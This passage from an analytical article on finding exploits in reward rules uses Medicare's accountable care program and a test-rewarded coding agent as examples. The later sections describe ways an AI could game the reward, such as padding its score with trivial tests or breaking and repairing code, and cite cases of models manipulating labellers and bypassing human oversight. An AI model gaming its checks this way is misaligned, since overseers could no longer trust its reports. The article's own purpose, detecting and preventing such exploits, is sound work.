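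CMS could learn more by following denied patients for a year or two and comparing their health and total Medicare spending with those of similar patients in other states. It could then base part of each company's payment on that comparison, which would reflect the effects of late approvals and substitute treatments. The companies would wait longer for their money, and the comparison would be noisier than a count of denials. The payment would also have to depend on patients' health, because a company paid only for lower spending would still gain by refusing care that patients need.

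## How can a rule be tested for exploits before it is used?

A designer could work through WISeR's payment formula before anyone signs a contract and spot several of its gaps, such as the missing deduction when a refused patient gets a more expensive treatment. The seven questions in the table would reveal many exploits of this kind. In them, w(x) is the reward for a measured result x. The last column gives the answers for a tutoring firm that earns $10 for every point a pupil's score rises between monthly tests and loses nothing when it falls. Each test has an error with a standard deviation of 6 points.

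| Question | Calculation | Tutoring firm |
|---|---|---|
| What does an agent earn for doing nothing? | Average w over results that contain only noise | $34 a month |
| Does any loop pay? | Add up the rewards along a path that ends where it began | Yes: 10 points down and back up earns $100 |
| Does splitting or merging the same work change the reward? | Compare w(x + y) with w(x) + w(y) | No: two rises of 5 points earn as much as one of 10 |
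| Does added variance raise the reward when it adds no value? | Compare the average of w(x + noise) with w(x) | Yes: doubling the test's error raises the $34 to $68 |
| Does moving a result across a date raise the reward? | Compare w(x) + w(y) with w(x − m) + w(y + m) | No: 5 points of progress earn $50 in May or in June |
| Does quitting after a loss raise the reward? | Compare expected later pay from staying with that from starting again | No: the firm never has to make up a fall |
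| Does undoing the result after payment cost anything? | Subtract the reward when the result is lost from the reward when it lasts | No: the firm keeps the money if the pupil forgets everything |

Estimating how much a rule rewards noise takes data, ideally from applying the rule to old records of agents who had no reason to game it. For the remaining questions, algebra or a computer search over short sequences of actions is often enough. A rule with an exploit may still be usable, because the exploit may lose the agent more than it gains, or gain less than honest work.

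### The Medicare Shared Savings Program

In the Medicare Shared Savings Program, groups of doctors, hospitals and other providers, called accountable care organizations (ACOs), take responsibility for the total cost of their Medicare patients' care. CMS sets a spending target for each ACO, called a benchmark, based on past spending and adjusted for patients' health and wider cost trends. An ACO that spends less than its benchmark can keep part of the difference if it also meets a quality standard.

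The regulation (eCFR, *Calculation of shared savings and losses under the BASIC track*) contains three protections against noise. A group that isn't liable for losses must beat its benchmark by a minimum percentage, which falls from 3.9% for 5,000 patients to 2% for 60,000 or more. Once past the minimum, it shares in the savings from the first dollar. CMS also ignores any part of a patient's yearly cost above the 99th percentile of national spending. Finally, CMS waits three months after the year ends for late bills, then adds an estimate for those still missing.

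Groups that share losses can choose a minimum of zero, a fixed minimum between 0.5% and 2%, or the one that depends on size. The same percentage then applies to losses.

The table shows how gains and losses are divided. It draws on the regulation, CHCS's *Comparison of Risk and Reward Under Basic Track and Enhanced Track*, a summary by the ACO trade association NAACOS, and CMS's *2026 Shared Savings Program Fast Facts* (2026).

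| Track | Groups in 2026 | Share of savings | Limit on gains | Share of losses | Limit on losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC, levels A and B | 24% | 40% | 10% of benchmark | None | |
| BASIC, levels C and D | 2% | 50% | 10% of benchmark | 30% | C: 2% of members' Medicare revenue or 1% of benchmark, whichever is lower. D: twice that |
| BASIC, level E | 16% | 50% | 10% of benchmark | 30% | In 2019–20, 8% of revenue or 4% of benchmark, whichever was lower |
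| ENHANCED | 58% | Up to 75% | 20% of benchmark | 40% to 75% | 15% of benchmark |

Level E groups will keep 60% of savings instead of 50% under agreements that start in 2027 or later, according to National Law Review's *What CMS's 2027 Fee Schedule Changes Mean for Shared Savings Program ACOs* (2026).

### What a small group earns from luck

Suppose a group has 5,000 patients and a benchmark of $12,000 for each, or $60 million in total, and changes nothing about its care. Its spending averages exactly the benchmark, but luck moves it by a standard deviation σ of 3%. If luck follows a normal distribution, a group that keeps a share b of its savings once they exceed a minimum m earns on average

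b × σ × φ(m/σ) × benchmark,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. With no minimum, φ(0) is about 0.40. If the group also pays a share of its losses and has no minimum, b is the difference between the two shares. The limits on gains and losses are left out, since they would rarely matter here unless the group's own revenue is small.

| Arrangement | Average yearly payment for doing nothing |
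|---|---|
| 40% of savings, no minimum | $287,000 |
| 40% of savings, 3.9% minimum | $123,000 |
| 60% of savings, 30% of losses, no minimum | $215,000 |
| 75% of savings, 40% of losses, no minimum | $251,000 |

The minimum removes more than half of the payment for luck, but about one idle group in ten would still pass it and collect about $1.3 million. Groups with real savings can also go unpaid, since one that cuts its spending by 2% passes only 26% of the time. CMS now lets some BASIC groups share savings at a reduced rate without reaching the minimum. If that rate were half the usual one, an idle group's average payment would rise to $205,000.

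The minimum works much better for large groups. If patients' luck is independent, a group of 60,000 has a standard deviation of 0.87%, so an idle group passes a 2% minimum about 1% of the time. It earns $1.15 per patient on average, compared with $25 for the small group.

A group that accepts losses can earn more from luck than one that doesn't, because it can choose a zero minimum and still keeps a larger share of gains than it pays of losses. The consultancy Milliman made the same point in *ACO minimum savings/(loss) rates* (2020) and found that 21% of groups in two-sided arrangements chose a zero minimum in 2016–2018. A cautious group might still prefer a minimum, since without one it has an even chance of owing money. CMS could stop paying for luck by making the two shares equal, but fewer groups might then join, since the programme is voluntary.

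### Loops, splitting and variance

When a group signs a new agreement, CMS resets its benchmark using recent spending, so a group could earn bonuses by temporarily spending more before the reset. Suppose a level E group, which keeps 60% of savings, raises its spending by $1.8 million a year during three benchmark years, then returns to its old level for five years. If the whole increase entered the benchmark, the group would collect $5.4 million in bonuses over those five years, and Medicare would also have paid $5.4 million for the extra care. In practice the gain would be smaller, because regional spending also affects the benchmark. The formula has this weakness, but the example is not evidence that any group has exploited it.

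The same reset creates a ratchet effect, because groups that save money get a lower benchmark next time. A commentator in AJMC's *Medicare Shared Savings Program continues to deliver savings, quality care* says this effect has driven many groups out of the program. CMS partly compensates by adding some past savings back to the new benchmark. Legal 500's *CMS Finalizes Major Changes Designed To Grow The Medicare Shared Savings Program* (2026) reports that the scaling factor for this adjustment will rise from 50% to 75% in 2027. For a group that had saved $2.4 million a year, that would raise the amount added back from roughly $1.2 million to $1.8 million, before any cap.

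A benchmark that depended only on other groups' spending would avoid both problems. But it would reward groups that already spent less, even if they changed nothing, and those groups would be the most eager to join. CMS is also reducing this reward. Starting with their second agreement, lower-spending ENHANCED groups will get a regional adjustment with a maximum weight of 35% instead of 50%.

A group can also earn more by splitting. Two idle level E groups of 5,000 patients each, receiving 60% of savings with no minimum, would earn $431,000 in total on average. A single group of 10,000 would earn $305,000, because more of the good and bad luck would cancel out.

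A group can earn more by changing its membership, even if nobody's care changes. From 2027, CMS will raise the benchmarks of groups that recruit doctors and patients new to such arrangements, by 5% multiplied by the share of new growth. If that share is 20%, the $60 million benchmark rises by up to $600,000, and a group that keeps 60% of savings earns up to $360,000 more. CMS intends the increase to reward recruitment, but it will appear in the results as savings on care.

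Added variance is especially valuable to a small group that must meet a minimum. If the standard deviation doubles from 3% to 6%, the idle group's average payment rises from $123,000 to $465,000. Limiting the costs counted for each patient reduces this variance. A single patient who costs $1.5 million would raise average spending in a group of 5,000 by $300, or 2.5% of the benchmark. If CMS counted only the first $150,000, the increase would be $30, but the group would gain nothing by controlling that patient's costs above the limit.

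### Dates, departures and reversals

The minimum gives groups a reason to move care from one year to the next. Suppose a one-sided group is on course to save 3.5% and earn nothing. If it postpones $240,000 of operations from December to January, it reaches 3.9% and earns $936,000. Sending bills late could also help, because bills that arrive after the three-month wait don't count individually, and an allowance based on typical delays wouldn't reflect one group's unusually late billing.

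A group that expects a bad year can save money by leaving. A level E group that expects to overspend by 3% would owe $540,000 if it stayed. CMS attaches payment consequences to termination, which can discourage a group from quitting halfway through a bad year, but the group can still leave before the year begins.

A designer should ask the same question about patients. Suppose a group expects 50 of its patients to each cost $20,000 more than the benchmark allows. Removing them from its list would produce $1 million of apparent savings. CMS assigns patients mainly by who provides their primary care, so a doctor who works for two practices might bill for expensive patients through the one outside the group. From 2028, if the same doctor also treats a patient through the group, CMS will ignore the outside bills when it assigns that patient, which should make this exploit harder.

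Finally, a group can save money now by skipping care that prevents larger costs later. Suppose it saves $500,000 this year, and the patients need $1 million of hospital treatment two years later. With a 60% share, the group gains $300,000 from the savings. If it stays and the later costs reduce its bonus, it then loses $600,000, and the exploit fails. The exploit succeeds if the group has left by then. It may also succeed if the hospital bills come in a benchmark year, when higher spending makes the next target easier to meet.

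### Are the reported savings real?

Groups in the Medicare Shared Savings Program spent $7.4 billion less than their benchmarks in 2025. These savings were nearly $1 billion larger than the year before, and Medicare kept $2.5 billion of them (LaPointe, *Medicare ACO program posts $2.5B in savings as CMS pushes growth*, 2026). The groups received $4.9 billion, and 80% of them earned a payment, according to CMS figures (The Priority Review, *Medicare Shared Savings Program saved more than $2.5 billion in 2025*, 2026). In 2024, 75% earned a payment (Fierce Healthcare, *Medicare ACOs saved $2.4B in 2024, setting a new record*, 2025).

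Independent luck cannot explain these results, because only about half the groups would have come in below their benchmarks if the benchmarks had been right on average and no group had changed its care. But generous benchmarks or selective membership could produce the same pattern as real savings. CMS also delayed the 2025 calculations to add a new limit to the benchmark formula, which restricts how far the forecast trend can fall below actual national growth. The limit applies retroactively to groups that started in 2024, 2025 or 2026. It could only have helped those groups, though it is unclear how much of the record it explains.

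Ryan and Markovitz (2023), in *Estimated Savings From the Medicare Shared Savings Program*, compared bonuses with estimates of what spending would have been without the programme. They applied two earlier estimates of its effect to 2013–2021 and concluded that the programme had cost CMS between $775 million and $2.063 billion. That figure includes higher payments to private Medicare plans, whose rates follow spending in traditional Medicare. The loss was at most about 0.028% of spending, but the official figures showed savings.

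The pandemic contributed to the loss. Bonuses rose from $112 per patient in 2019 to $215 in 2020, because patients used less care and CMS had fixed the benchmarks beforehand. A minimum based on group size doesn't protect against luck that all groups share. If spending everywhere falls 5% below the benchmarks, the largest and smallest groups both pass their minimums.

Ryan and Markovitz had no estimates of the programme's effect after 2016, so they assumed it stayed constant. Groups may have improved with experience, or later entrants may have done worse, so the study doesn't refute the 2025 figures. It does show how far savings against a benchmark can differ from savings against what would have happened without the programme.

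Selection is another reason for doubt. *Exit Rates of Accountable Care Organizations That Serve High Proportions of Beneficiaries* found that 168 groups, or 29% of those studied, left between 2012 and 2018. Ryan and Markovitz cite research that found smaller savings after accounting for departures and for differences in doctors and patients. Using 2014 data, *Regional cost and experience, not size or hospital inclusion* predicted that a group had a 7% chance of earning a bonus where Medicare spent $7,000 per person and a 53% chance where it spent $11,000. Expensive regions may have more waste to cut, but groups there also had more to gain from joining.

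### Bills that nobody in the group sent

In 2023, Medicare's spending on urinary catheters rose steeply because of what looked like fraud by a small number of suppliers. Many of the patients belonged to accountable care organizations (ACOs), so the bills counted toward the spending of groups that had never ordered the catheters. CMS later removed the suspect payments from its 2023 calculations and adopted a standing procedure for handling billing it considers significant, anomalous and highly suspect.

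The protections against noise did little here because the false bills biased spending upward. Suppose they add $3,000 to the cost of 2% of patients. Few of these patients reach the cap at the 99th percentile, so almost all of the false cost counts. Average spending rises by $60 per patient, or 0.5% of the benchmark, whether the group has 5,000 patients or 60,000. In a group of 5,000 that keeps 60% of its savings, the bonus falls by $180,000. If the same bills fell in a benchmark year, they would raise the target and increase later bonuses. CMS therefore has to remove them from both the benchmark and the spending compared with it.

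A steady amount of false billing would largely cancel out, since it would raise benchmarks and spending together. KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* puts improper payments at 7.3% of traditional Medicare spending in 2026, though this includes administrative errors as well as fraud. The damage comes from sudden changes in false billing that affect some groups more than others.

None of the seven questions would have revealed this problem, because they are all about what the agent can gain by changing its own behaviour. A designer can add a stress test that multiplies one type of bill by ten in some regions and recalculates everyone's pay.

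### A coding agent rewarded for passing tests

The same questions apply to a learned policy that writes software and is rewarded with the share of tests its program passes. If 70 of 100 tests pass before it starts, it gets a reward of 0.7 for doing nothing, so the designer should subtract the starting share. Unreliable tests also reward luck. If five tests each pass at random half the time and the system keeps the best of ten runs, an unchanged program scores 4.1 passes on those tests on average, instead of 2.5 from a single run.

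Rewarding only the final share of tests that pass leaves no loops to exploit. Rewarding each newly passing test, without deducting for newly failing ones, lets the agent earn reward repeatedly by breaking code and repairing it. If the agent can write tests, it can exploit splitting by adding trivial ones. With 60 of 100 tests passing, adding 100 trivial tests that pass raises the share to 80%. Variance doesn't affect the average share, but a bonus for passing every test would favour a program that passes all of them half the time over one that always passes half of them.

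If the agent knows when grading happens, it can postpone a necessary but risky change until afterwards. If the designer discards attempts that run out of time, the agent can raise its average score by letting bad attempts expire. For example, two attempts that would score 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.6, but the average is 0.9 if the worse one expires. If the program stops working a month after training, the reward does not fall.

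### Exploits that the checks would miss

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them new and told by the scientists involved. Dharna, Lu and colleagues distinguish gaming a training signal from breaking the intended constraints of the environment, and argue that today's large general-purpose models can make both problems worse. The table combines examples from their paper with two exploits from earlier research. The cleaning robot is their illustration, not one of the 26 cases.

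| Exploit | Would the seven questions reveal it? |
|---|---|
| A boat circles to collect bonus items and never finishes the race | Yes, the loop pays |
| A bicycle earns reward for approaching its goal and rides in circles | Yes, the loop pays |
| A robot that should minimise visible clutter hides things in the wrong cabinets | No, the measure itself is wrong |
| A game-playing agent seeks drug-induced hallucinations to feign success | No, the agent changes what the measure records |
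| A language model manipulates a labelling system to appear better | No, for the same reason |
| A system bypasses human oversight of a physical task | No, unless the designer had listed that action |

The questions test a rule's arithmetic, and they depend on the designer knowing how the measure works and what the agent can do. Dharna and colleagues chose surprising cases, so their collection doesn't show how common each type of exploit is. The researchers also mostly left out tests staged to provoke bad behaviour. But in several of their examples the agent interferes with the measurement, and a designer is unlikely to find that kind of exploit by algebra.

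Audits can detect some of these exploits. Suppose an exploit earns G, an audit catches it with probability p, and anyone caught loses the gain and pays a fine. The exploit is unprofitable only if the fine exceeds G(1 − p)/p. With a gain of $200,000 and a 5% chance of detection, the fine has to exceed $3.8 million, which a small group could not pay. If auditors concentrate on suspicious results and catch half of the cheating, a fine of just over $200,000 is enough. For a learned policy, the designer can make the penalty as large as necessary, but the policy learns slowly from rare penalties. If auditors check one answer in 1,000, a training batch of 64 answers has only a 6% chance of containing a checked one.

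A hidden measure is one that the agent can't see and the reward doesn't include. If a program passes 95% of the visible tests but only 70 of 100 similar hidden ones, the 25-point gap is too large to be explained by sampling error, which is about 5 points. For ACOs, CMS could look at emergency visits or deaths among patients who have left a group's list. A hidden measure loses its value if the designer keeps choosing whichever policy scores best on it, because this selects for high scores on the measure, just as including it in the reward would.

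In an adversarial trial, the designer pays people, or trains a policy, to earn as much reward as possible without improving the true outcome. For the Medicare programme, the designer could give a team the draft formula and a set of simulated patients, and offer a prize for earning the largest bonus without improving care. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attempts would succeed. This estimate applies only to attackers of the same ability, and a more capable model may succeed.

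The trial also has to offer realistic rewards. Suppose an exploit costs a group $100,000 to set up and makes its savings look $600,000 larger. If a cautious pilot pays 10% of savings, the exploit earns $60,000, which is less than it costs, so groups have no financial reason to use it. At the full rate of 60%, it earns $360,000. A pilot that pays a few groups the full rate is more likely to expose the exploit than one that pays many groups a low rate.
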